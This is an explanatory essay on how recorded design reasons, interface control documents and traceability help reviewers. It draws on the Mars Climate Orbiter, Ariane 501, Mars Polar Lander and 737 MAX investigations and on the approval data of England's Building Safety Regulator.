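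The tidy version also addresses poor organisation. Parnas and Clements complained that programmers often write things down in the order they think of them, so readers can't find what they need or notice what is missing. People who write documents near the end of a project also take the main decisions for granted and record the small details they are afraid of forgetting. Leveson reports that the inquiry into the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket similarly found that the structure of the documentation made it hard to review critical decisions and the reasons for them.

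Parnas and Clements offered their requirements document for the A-7E aircraft as evidence. Testers still used it extensively to choose their tests years after it was written. This suggests that such a document can stay useful for years, but it doesn't show that reviewers found more faults using it than they would have using an honest history.

One argument for recording the true history is that a tidy record leaves out facts a reviewer could use. Suppose the robot's team had inherited a speed governor fixed at 1.4 m/s from an earlier model, and did the stopping calculation afterwards. The tidy record would present 1.4 m/s as derived from the half-metre rule. The calculation would be just as valid, but a reviewer who knew about the old governor would ask what kind of floor the earlier model had worked on, and whether anyone had seriously considered 1.2 m/s. Parnas and Clements themselves list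 favourite ideas and reused software among the reasons real design isn't rational, and these are also good places for a reviewer to look for faults.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker here too. A reader can check a proof without its history because all the premises are on the page. A design depends on the assumptions in W, and no one can tell from the page whether they are complete. A note that the robot overshot its mark in a test one damp morning might lead a reviewer to the missing assumption, but it is the kind of detail someone would delete when tidying the record.

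The two views differ less than they seem to, because Parnas and Clements recorded every alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for considering it and for rejecting it. Their documents leave out the order of events and, sometimes, the real motive for a choice.

A lecture slide in the University of Washington's *Rational design process* also argues for tidying on the grounds that designers who can't write a rational account afterwards probably have an unclear design. That seems right, but being able to write one is weaker evidence that the design is clear, because a capable engineer can usually find a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. The same doubt applies to an AI system's explanation of its own plan.

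A reviewer with limited time is better off starting with the tidy account, because checking whether a design meets its requirement is quicker from an orderly argument than from years of meeting notes. The history is most useful for tracing where the assumptions came from. Designers could keep most of that benefit in the tidy account by marking which choices they inherited and which they justified only afterwards. For the robot, this would take one more line under "Context": "We took the 1.4 m/s governor from the previous model."

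## How do interface control documents make separately built parts checkable?

The robot's 0.1 s reaction time depends on both the scanner and the brake controller, so the teams that build them need an interface control document. This is an agreed, change-controlled description of what passes between two parts of a system.

INCOSE (2016), the international society for systems engineers, lists what each side must know before anyone can define an interface: the characteristics of both systems at the boundary, what crosses it (such as current, data or heat) and what carries it (such as bolts, wires or pipes). Under the European space sector's common standard, ECSS's *Interface management* (2015), an interface control document must state units, tolerances and any conversions from non-metric units, and describe how the interface behaves and any limits on its use. A checklist at the back sorts possible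 entries into 17 groups. For a signal, these entries include whether a low voltage means true or false, the response time, how errors are handled and what the circuit does when it is off. ECSS warns that no such list can be complete.

An invented document for the robot's scanner and brake controller might contain these entries:

| Item | What one side guarantees | What the other side assumes |
|---|---|---|
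| Meaning | The scanner sends 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a clear path | The controller reads 1 as an obstacle |
| Delay | The scanner reports an obstacle within 60 ms of detecting it | The controller needs the remaining 40 ms to apply the brakes |
| Gap between messages | The scanner leaves 25 to 30 ms | The controller can handle 20 to 50 ms |
| Power | The controller supplies 23 to 25 V | The scanner needs 22 to 26 V |
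| Failure | A failed scanner sends nothing | The controller treats more than 50 ms of silence as a failure and brakes |

### Agreeing and changing the document

Under the ECSS standard, the customer buying both parts (or the customer's delegate) is responsible for the interface as a whole, and each supplier is responsible for its own side. While the design is changing, only the customer has to sign the document. Before the critical design review of the first part, all parties sign it and it becomes "frozen" so that manufacturing can begin.

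Changing a frozen document requires a written request that shows the old content, the new content and when the change takes effect. Each supplier reports how the change would affect its part, and everyone has to sign before anyone may implement it. The customer also has to tell all parties why a change was approved or refused. Signed changes apply at once, even if the next edition of the document is months away. A reviewer who receives the document without these changes may check a part against limits that no longer apply.

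NASA's *Interface Management* requires unanimous approval for interfaces that need every side's agreement. It also calls for projects to keep the rationale for interface decisions and the assumptions they made when approving or denying a change.

### Reviewing one part at a time

A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. The robot's scanner, brake controller, brakes, speed governor, motor and battery make 15 pairs, while a spacecraft with 100 units has 4,950. Few of these pairs interact much, but somebody has to work out which ones do. ECSS requires suppliers to list at least the interfaces that cross a contractual boundary and any others the customer selects.

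Leaving a pair off the list means assuming that the two parts don't affect each other. This can be wrong even when no wire connects them, because a motor can electrically disturb a nearby scanner. NASA's *Interface Requirements Document Outline* therefore has headings for electromagnetic interference, noise and vibration as well as power and data.

For the pairs on the list, the document saves reviewers a lot of work. Someone reviewing the brake controller can rely on the document's description of the scanner without opening the scanner's design. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the scanner belongs to W, the assumptions about the world that the controller works in.

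The reasoning has two steps. Each part comes with a conditional guarantee: if its inputs stay within the agreed limits, its outputs will too. With A for a part's assumptions and G for its guarantees, this is

A ⇒ G

The reviewer then checks that one side's guarantees cover the other side's assumptions:

G(scanner) ⇒ A(controller)

For a range of values, this means the guaranteed range must fit inside the assumed one. The scanner's guaranteed gap of 25 to 30 ms fits inside the controller's assumed range of 20 to 50 ms. In the other direction, the controller's guaranteed 23 to 25 V fits inside the scanner's assumed range of 22 to 26 V.

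The argument also has to start from a guarantee that does not depend on the other part. The scanner works only if the controller supplies power, and the controller brakes in time only if the scanner sends messages. If the power supply also depended on the messages, the argument would be circular, so the controller's team has to guarantee the voltage whatever the scanner sends.

Suppose the scanner's supplier offers a faster model that reports obstacles within 45 ms instead of 60 ms and sends a message every 10 ms. The new scanner does better in the supplier's tests, and the controller still passes its own tests, which use messages 25 ms apart. But the controller takes 20 ms to process each message and queues the rest. After one second of driving, the scanner has sent 100 messages and the controller has processed 50. A warning sent at that moment waits behind the other 50 for a second, during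 which the robot travels 1.4 m without braking.

A reviewer could catch this by noticing that 10 ms is outside the range of 20 to 50 ms, without knowing how either part works internally. The controller's team could also catch it, because the change procedure requires their signature before the supplier can alter the message rate.

However, comparing the two columns does not show that the parts behave as the document describes, so ECSS divides verification into three steps. The parties check the document against the interface requirements, each supplier shows before delivery that its own part complies with the document, and the customer tests the parts together.

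Some evidence suggests that interfaces deserve this attention. Leveson cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system were one of the two most common sources of the safety-related errors.

Leveson's work suggests a limit to reviewing parts separately. In most of the accidents she studied, the components worked as specified and the loss came from their combined behaviour. An interface document can prevent such losses only when its authors thought of the interaction, so somebody still has to review the whole system.

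### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the spacecraft's loss to a single file passed between the two teams.

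The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array built up momentum in the wheels, and small thrusters had to fire occasionally to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file that the navigators used to work out the trajectory.

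The interface document for this file, the Software Interface Specification, required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would contain the number 10, and the navigation software would read it as 10 newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft's onboard software made the same calculation in the correct units.

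The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators. A list of interfaces can easily omit a pair like the solar array and the navigation software.

The team had several chances to notice the error. Formatting faults made the file unusable for the first four months, so the navigators modelled the firings using the contractor's emails about their timing. Within a week of starting to use the file in April 1999, they saw signs that it understated the pushes. They could not measure the pushes well from Earth, because the Doppler shift of a radio signal shows movement only along the line of sight, and most of each push was at right angles to it. The spacecraft also sent back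 its own velocity figures, which might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not learn about these figures until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems.

On 15 September the team made its last planned course correction, aiming to pass 226 km above Mars at the closest point. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared one, and the arrival sequence went ahead on 23 September. The signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. Six days later, engineers found the units error. With the correct figures, the calculated closest point was 57 km.

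### How the wrong units passed the tests

NASA's board found that the developers had not properly used the interface specification when they wrote and tested the ground software. It found no evidence of an end-to-end test that would have followed the data from the thruster calculation to its use in navigation. It also could not establish whether anyone had independently verified the software.

In a second report on the loss, NASA (2000) added that tests of the software module, and later of the navigation algorithms, had missed the error. The project had not identified the module as mission-critical, a label that would have brought it closer review. JPL had also barely overseen Lockheed Martin's work on the subsystems.

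Leveson reports the developers' explanation of the error. They had reused software from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. Its thruster equation correctly included the 4.45 conversion factor, but the factor was hard to spot and no obvious comment explained it. Mars Climate Orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers replaced the equation with one from the thrusters' manufacturer. The new equation used English units, and nobody added the conversion factor to it. A comment in the original software explaining that the factor converted pounds to newtons, as the interface specification required, might have prevented the error.

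The acceptance test then compared the software's output with hand-calculated reference values that contained the same error, so the numbers agreed. According to the developers, the test apparently did not use the interface specification. A tester working from the specification would have expected 44.5 for a firing of 10 pound-seconds and found 10 in the file.

The board's account and the developers' are compatible but differ in emphasis. The board recommended more training for the programmers in following the specification, while the developers pointed to the hidden factor. Leveson asks why no other specification described the calculation or, if one did, why the engineers did not consult it.

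Other accounts conflict on the facts. According to Leveson, the journalist James Oberg claimed in *IEEE Spectrum* that JPL never specified the units, but the board and the developers both say the specification required metric units. The developers had the most to gain from blaming a missing requirement, so their agreement with the board is good evidence that the requirement existed. The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* describes a data table in the wrong units with no explicit label. It puts the error at a factor of about three, which does not match the conversion from pounds to newtons.

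The board found that the mistake made the figures too low by a factor of 4.45, and the arithmetic supports this finding. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a staff training case study, states at one point that the mistake increased the figures by that factor. But it also explains that each real change in the trajectory was larger than the calculated one, which is what happens when the figures are too low.

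According to the board, the interface document correctly required the units that the navigators assumed, so a reviewer who compared the document with their assumption would have found nothing wrong. The document did not prevent the failure because nobody effectively checked the software's output against it. In the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, NASA's Carl Pilcher declined to blame Lockheed Martin alone, saying "our systems designed to recognize and correct human error failed us".

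To close this gap for Mars Polar Lander, which was still on its way to Mars, the board recommended auditing all data passing between JPL's navigators and the spacecraft's operators for compliance with the interface specifications. It also wanted the people who used the ground software to sign off on that software, and a verification matrix that included every interface control document. For the robot, this would mean giving each line of the scanner's interface document its own row in the traceability table, with a test whose expected result comes from the document.

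## Which accident investigations found that reviewers had not seen the reasons?

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter even though the interface document was correct, but investigators of other failures have reported that reviewers did not see the reasoning behind a design. The inquiry into the failed first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 found that an assumption in its software was, in practice, hidden from outside reviewers. Investigators of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander suggested more tentatively that knowing a requirement's purpose might have helped. A 2019 review of the Boeing 737 MAX found that the certifying authority knew too little about one flight-control function to judge it independently.

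### Ariane 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, as Flight 501. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the rocket lost all guidance information, swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES set up an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement.

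The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Each ran an alignment function, which finds the direction of gravity and of north while the rocket stands still on the pad. The function had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. As the rocket climbed, a number related to its horizontal velocity grew too large for the integer the software tried to convert it into, which caused an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error.

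The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart.

The alignment function was still running because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Ariane rockets, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more and the launch window might close. Leaving the function running made a quick restart possible, which launch crews used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the function, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. In a traceability table it would have been an orphan, like the warehouse robot's fast mode.

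The developers knew that number conversions could fail. They analysed every operation that might cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them but not the other three, one of which later failed. They did not protect all seven because they had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the processor. They chose to leave these three unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

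That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable because Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the limit on this variable was an assumption about the world that held for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's.

### What Ariane's reviewers could see

The board found no reference to a justification for this decision directly in the source code. Project partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, but the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". An outsider reading the code would have seen four protected variables and three unprotected ones, with nothing nearby to explain the difference.

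Even a reviewer who found the justification would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to test it. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The specification did not state the unit's operating limits either. The board wanted to make stating these limits mandatory for every mission-critical device, because comparing them with the new trajectory would have shown that the unit did not suit it. An interface control document allows the same comparison of ranges.

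Lions praised the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents". The difficulty was finding one piece of reasoning among them and testing it against a new rocket. Trace links could have led a reviewer to the old argument, but someone would still have had to check whether it held for Ariane 5.

The board called the review process a contributory factor in the failure, though it noted that reviews had dealt with thousands of problems and that software errors of this type are hard to detect. The reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limitations or realised that the tests were too narrow to expose them. They had also missed the possible effects of running the alignment function in flight.

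Testing could have exposed the fault without any recorded reasons. The board concluded that the supplier could have revealed the failure by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. Nobody ran the turntable test beforehand, mainly because the specification did not contain the trajectory. Engineers simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992.

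The Ariane accident gives some support to the view that good testing can replace recorded reasons. But neither the testers nor the reviewers had the trajectory data, so testing was not much of an independent safeguard.

### What the Ariane board recommended

The board's recommendation R9 was that people from outside the project should help review specifications, code and justification documents, and that these reviews should "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". Ariane's analysis of risky conversions would have passed a check that it had been done, since it covered every such operation and had the partners' agreement. Reviewers who considered its substance would have asked how large the horizontal variable could get on this particular rocket.

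R12 was to give justification documents the same attention as code and to improve the ways of keeping the two consistent. R5, which ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* gives in full, was for engineers to identify every assumption that the flight software and its justification documents implicitly made about the values equipment supplies, then check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

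In its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to act on all the recommendations. One measure was to improve the exchange of information between equipment teams and the system's designers. The teams would explain how their units behave, both normally and when they fail, and the designers would explain how they would use the units in flight.

It is less certain that a better record would have saved the rocket. The engineers who made the decision knew the reasoning and accepted it. The board also found that nobody at the time had analysed or fully understood what values the variable might reach after lift-off. If the engineers had written down their justification, it might have been a single confident sentence about a large margin. To help a reviewer, it would have had to give the largest expected value and the flight path it came from, so that an outsider could ask for the Ariane 5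 figure.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to touch down on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. Nobody heard from it after it turned to enter the atmosphere. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data from the lander during its descent, so investigators had to work from its design and from tests. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists seven plausible failures. The board had little doubt that the most probable was the descent engines shutting down too early.

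Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Engineers knew that the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m above the ground.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It stored that result and never cleared it. At a height of 40 m, it checked each sensor's health by testing whether the sensor was already signalling touchdown. The false signal had stopped by then, so the sensor passed. With a sensor marked healthy and a touchdown stored, the software would have cut the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s.

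Whether a false signal had this effect depended on how long it lasted. At 20 milliseconds or more it always produced two positive readings, and below 10 milliseconds it never did. For a duration of T milliseconds between these limits, with random timing, the chance is

(T − 10)/10

so a 16-millisecond signal would do it 60 per cent of the time. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at temperatures like those on Mars. A false signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines.

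| Test | Leg at 0° | Leg at 120° | Leg at 240° | Legs that would have stopped the engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 ms | 26.5 ms | 7.3 ms | 120° |
| Second | 16 ms | 12 ms | 25 ms | 0° and 240° |

One sentence in the system requirements should have prevented this. It prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 m. The restriction was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals, but the sentence mentioned neither. The sentence before it required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, and explained that this would keep the load on the processor constant.

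Whoever wrote the more detailed software requirements then carried over everything except the protective sentence. A completeness check on trace links might not have caught this, because the sentence shared a numbered paragraph with the instruction about reading the sensors early, and that paragraph did lead to a software requirement. Testers worked from the software requirements, so they had no test for the missing sentence.

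Leveson reports that the investigators speculated that the software designers or a reviewer might have discovered the missing requirement if they had known the rationale. This seems plausible, because a designer who knew only that the data should not be used above 40 m might have thought the software complied, since it did not stop the engines above that height. Knowing that unfolding legs cause false signals would have given the designer a reason to clear the stored result. The 2001 lander's programmers later made this correction with one extra line of code.

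A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, the team formally reviewed the touchdown code but did not consider these signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The board thought this engineer would probably have known about the signals and could have told the software designers.

### The test that nobody repeated

In June 1998, engineers unfolded the lander's legs with the touchdown software running. The false signals were probably present, but the software did not receive them because an error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and the software detected nothing. After they corrected the wiring and pushed again, the software detected a touchdown, but they did not repeat the leg-unfolding test.

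The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA appointed to compare recent missions, also reported the wiring error and the failure to repeat the test. The software fault was eventually found by chance, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines later shut down prematurely.

Other reviewers had suspected this failure before the landing. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for ways the landing could go wrong, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. They had no remaining concerns after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing, but the software did not behave as intended.

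These experts already knew the danger the requirement was meant to prevent, which weakens the argument that reviewers only needed to know its purpose. Evidence from the code itself, or from a test with a brief false signal, would have helped them more than the contractor's description.

The JPL Special Review Board found that reviewers in the project's earlier subsystem reviews had identified most of the technical issues in its report. The project usually accepted the contractor's answers to their concerns without an independent technical check, and some of those answers were inadequate. More complete records would have done little to help reviewers who had already raised the right concern.

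### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, Reuters). Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically.

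The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. After the crashes it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which included members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a review of how the FAA certified the flight controls, not an investigation of the crashes. The findings are the team's own, but the recommendations compile members' views and did not need unanimous support.

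Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. JATR found that Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to reflect these changes, had not adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions, and had not consistently updated its hazard analyses. Anyone who relied on the certification documents could have been reading about an earlier version of MCAS.

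The documents submitted to the FAA also contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. In JATR's view, this omission and the "extensive and fragmented documentation" made it difficult to assess whether the aircraft fully complied with the rules. The JATR team had this difficulty even though it spent two weeks intensively examining documents held by Boeing. This is fairly direct evidence that scattered records make a design harder to review, even for experts who know which function to look at.

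The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. JATR accepted that delegation is common and need not make aircraft less safe. In this case, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work on the system was adequate.

A separate FAA board evaluated pilot training. It was not fully aware of MCAS because information about the software had been removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. The board lacked basic facts about what MCAS did, as well as the reasons for its design, so it could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

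JATR found that the MCAS design relied on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration, and that nobody had examined in enough detail whether they suited the new aircraft. The Ariane board had also found a problem with reuse.

Boeing's hazard assessment recorded the assumption that a pilot who felt high forces on the controls would act immediately to reduce them. Boeing had taken this assumption from FAA guidance, but the crews on the accident flights did not respond as assumed. Recording the assumption had made it possible to challenge, but Boeing and the FAA could easily treat it as settled because it came from official guidance. JATR therefore recommended that assumptions be challenged as well as made visible.

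JATR also found problems unrelated to the documents. The FAA's oversight office was short of staff, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reportedly faced undue pressure. In his covering letter, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, only raised the question of whether inadequate communication contributed to the failure to deal with the consequences of changing MCAS.

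### The lost history of Titan/Centaur

Engineers can also lose the history of how they check a design. In April 1999, a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a US military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. According to Leveson, many of the people who designed the Centaur software process had left by then, and much of its history was lost. The people who remained did not know enough about the whole process to notice that it never tested the data actually loaded for flight. They also did not know that their test facilities could run such a test.

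### Inferring causes from failures

All these investigators worked backwards from a loss, so they knew which of thousands of design decisions had mattered and could look for the record of that one. The Ariane reviewers had to examine the documents for a whole rocket without knowing which decision would matter. A justification that seems badly hidden after an accident may have been no harder to find than hundreds of others that never mattered.

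Ariane 5 would probably have survived if its engineers had switched off the alignment function at lift-off, and repeating the leg test might have saved Mars Polar Lander. So even if missing reasons contributed to these losses, recording the reasons was not the only way to prevent them, and perhaps not the most reliable.

Like Leveson's study of five accidents, these reports do not show how many projects succeeded with equally poor records. Let M mean that a project's reasons are missing and F that the project fails. Studies of accidents can estimate P(M | F), the share of failed projects with missing reasons. To find out whether missing reasons make failure more likely, we have to compare P(F | M) with P(F | not M). Bayes' theorem relates them:

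P(F | M) / P(F | not M) = [P(M | F) / P(not M | F)] × [P(not M) / P(M)]

The last factor depends on how often reasons are missing across all projects. Suppose investigators find that reasons were missing in 80 per cent of failed projects.

| Share of all projects with missing reasons | Risk of failure compared with other projects |
|---|---|
| 80% | the same |
| 60% | about 2.7 times as high |
| 40% | 6 times as high |

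The same accident reports could therefore be evidence that inadequate records of rationale have a large effect or none. Leveson remarks that such records are very common, which suggests that the true share of projects with them is high and weakens the case that they contribute to accidents.

Even a clear difference in failure rates would not show that missing records caused it, because a rushed project may both keep poor records and test too little. Much of the staff developing Mars Polar Lander worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. The JPL Special Review Board thought these hours, and having only one person in many key technical areas, had led to a breakdown in communication between groups.

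The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team came closer to a fair comparison, because it examined three successful missions alongside three failures. It attributed the difference to experienced management, adequate margins, use of expertise, and thorough testing and review. Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander together cost about $190 million, roughly the same as the successful Mars Pathfinder alone, and the team judged them underfunded by at least 30 per cent. Its main lessons did not include recording design reasons. That counts only slightly against the importance of recorded reasons, because the team compared just six missions, knew how each had ended and concentrated on management.

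Accident reports can also understate the importance of missing reasons. Leveson noticed that several investigations blamed software without looking closely at how engineers developed it. Investigators who do not ask why a programmer made an error are unlikely to discover that the programmer never saw the reason for a requirement.

Perhaps the most useful comparison is between Ariane 5 and Ariane 4. The same type of inertial unit flew on Ariane 4 with the horizontal variable unprotected and never failed in this way, because Ariane 4's flight path kept the variable within its limit. The poorly recorded assumption that the variable would stay within that limit became dangerous only when engineers moved the unit to a different rocket. MCAS and the Mars Climate Orbiter thruster software also relied on earlier work that needed to be re-examined in a new setting. These cases support recording reasons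 when somebody may later reuse or change a design more strongly than they support the broader claim that every review suffers without recorded reasons.

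## What have regulators learned from designs submitted or kept without their reasons?

Unlike accident investigators, regulators mostly review projects that will never fail, so their files give a better idea of how often designers leave out their reasons.

England now makes written reasons a condition of approval for tall buildings. After a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 and the government set up the Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023, developers have needed the regulator's approval, called gateway 2, before starting work on a higher-risk building. Higher-risk buildings include residential buildings over 18 metres high. Gateway 3 comes after the work is finished and before anyone moves in.

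### What applicants have to explain

*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require every application to contain a compliance statement. The statement must set out the approach taken to each element of the building, the reasons for it, and why it is appropriate and ensures compliance with the building regulations. This amounts to a design rationale and a satisfaction argument for every element. But the paragraph that defines the statement doesn't mention rejected alternatives or assumptions. A compliance statement for the warehouse robot would need the stopping calculation, but it could leave out the rejected alternative of 1.2 m/s, and it would include the assumption of a dry floor only if its writers realised that the calculation depended on it.

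According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Getting building control applications right*, applicants used to cite a part of the regulations and attach hundreds of pages of plans, often without context. They now have to identify what must comply, state which standards they used and why those suit the project, and support their conclusion with evidence. For cladding (the panels on a building's outer walls), they should explain how the panels are fixed, what load they impose and how the building carries it. The regulator suggests giving the application to a colleague who has not worked on the project. If the colleague can follow the argument without sifting through technical drawings, the level of detail is probably about right.

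The Building Safety Regulator's *Criteria for validating, approving or rejecting building control applications* lists the grounds on which the law prevents approval. One is that the application has too little detail to determine whether the work would comply. The regulator must therefore reject a sound design if the application doesn't show that it is sound.

### The first applications

The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) covers early applications, from October 2023 to March 2025. Of those with an outcome, 31 per cent were approved and 69 per cent were invalid, withdrawn or rejected. An invalid application lacks basic documents, so nobody assesses the design. FIS (2025), a trade body for interior construction, noted that almost half of the 2,108 applications were still waiting for a decision and that the approval rate for new buildings was only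 23 per cent.

Tim Galloway, the regulator's deputy head, told the trade magazine Building Design that his staff were turning back about 75 per cent of applications. About 40 per cent of all applications failed to meet requirements, and another 35 per cent lacked key information. One applicant had written "it complies" on the form without showing how the scheme complied with the regulations. Others had not shown that the foundations could support the building or that escape routes would stay free of smoke.

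"It complies" has the same defect as the robot's "maximum speed 1.4 m/s". It may be true, but a reviewer cannot tell.

The regulator later analysed a selection of the applications it had rejected after validation, the initial check for basic documents. An application could fail for several reasons.

| Ground for rejection | New buildings | Existing buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough detail | 73% | 89% |
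| The work would contravene building regulations | 45% | 50% |

In about half of these cases, the application revealed a fault in the design itself. The figures for detail are harder to interpret because a missing drawing and a missing reason both count as too little detail. They show that submissions commonly lacked detail, but not how many lacked reasons.

Two less common failings also made the designs hard to review. Among the rejected applications, 43 per cent of those for existing buildings described only a small part of the planned work, and 27 per cent of those for new buildings did not adequately explain how the developer would manage changes during construction. Boeing's outdated certification documents for MCAS show why a reviewer would want to know how changes will be managed.

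### What the approval rate counts

The approval rate later rose steeply, but the regulator also changed what it counted. Its November 2025 release gave a rate of 73 per cent alongside a count of 272 decisions of all types. FIS's *BSR publishes latest Gateway Two performance data and progress on remediation* (2025) attributes that rate only to applications made under an older procedure, and staff had been working through those applications with the applicants.

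A much lower figure appeared two months later. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data November 2025 to January 2026* (2026) counts 698 decisions in 12 weeks, of which 32 per cent were approvals, 39 per cent invalid applications, 15 per cent rejections and 13 per cent withdrawals.

In February 2026 the regulator began excluding invalid applications from its percentages, saying that stakeholders had asked for a better picture of how applications progressed. It reported an approval rate of 49 per cent for that month. But 273 of the 639 applications it closed were invalid, so it approved only about 28 per cent of all closed applications, slightly less than in January. This figure is rough because the outcomes published for February add up to 87 per cent. From March the regulator seems to have excluded withdrawn applications as well.

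The later rates come from the regulator's releases for March, 1 May, 30 May, June and November. The rate for 1 August is from Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), and the next two are from BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). The missing applications can be added back for three of these periods, using counts from the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026), the regulator's June tables and FIS (2026).

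| Period ending (2026) | Published approval rate | Invalid applications counted? | Approvals as a share of all closed applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | 32% | Yes | 32% |
| 25 February | 49% | No | about 28% |
| 29 March | 67% | No | no count |
| 1 May | 71% | No | about 37% |
| 30 May | 75% | No | no count |
| 28 June | 77% | No | about 40% |
| 1 August | 82% | No | about 44% |
| 31 August | 84% | No | no count |
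| 5 October | 87% | No | no count |
| 1 November | 92% | No | no count |

Between January and August, the published approval rate rose by 50 percentage points, while approvals as a share of all closed applications rose by about 12 points. The latest release reports 370 approvals among 403 decisions but omits the number of invalid or withdrawn applications at gateway 2. If there were about 300, as in the summer, approvals would make up about 53 per cent of all closed applications.

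The published rate shows how complete applications fare, so a developer with a complete application can reasonably use it. It is a poor guide to how often applicants submit a reviewable design, because it excludes invalid and withdrawn applications, which are the least reviewable. In the 12 weeks to 1 August, 257 of the 300 invalid or withdrawn applications were for refurbishment inside existing buildings.

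### Better submissions or more help?

The results improved during 2026, even with every application counted. The improvement may not be due to better explanations, because the regulator changed several other things at about the same time.

The regulator changed who reviewed applications. It used to assemble a new team for each one, mostly from outside firms, and this sometimes took five or six weeks (Oram, 2026, *Gateway approvals*). In August 2025 it set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings, with its own building inspectors, structural engineers and fire engineers. In its first year the unit decided 102 applications and approved 76, some with conditions. The regulator also began sending batches of similar applications to outside engineering firms, which typically returned their assessments in about four weeks.

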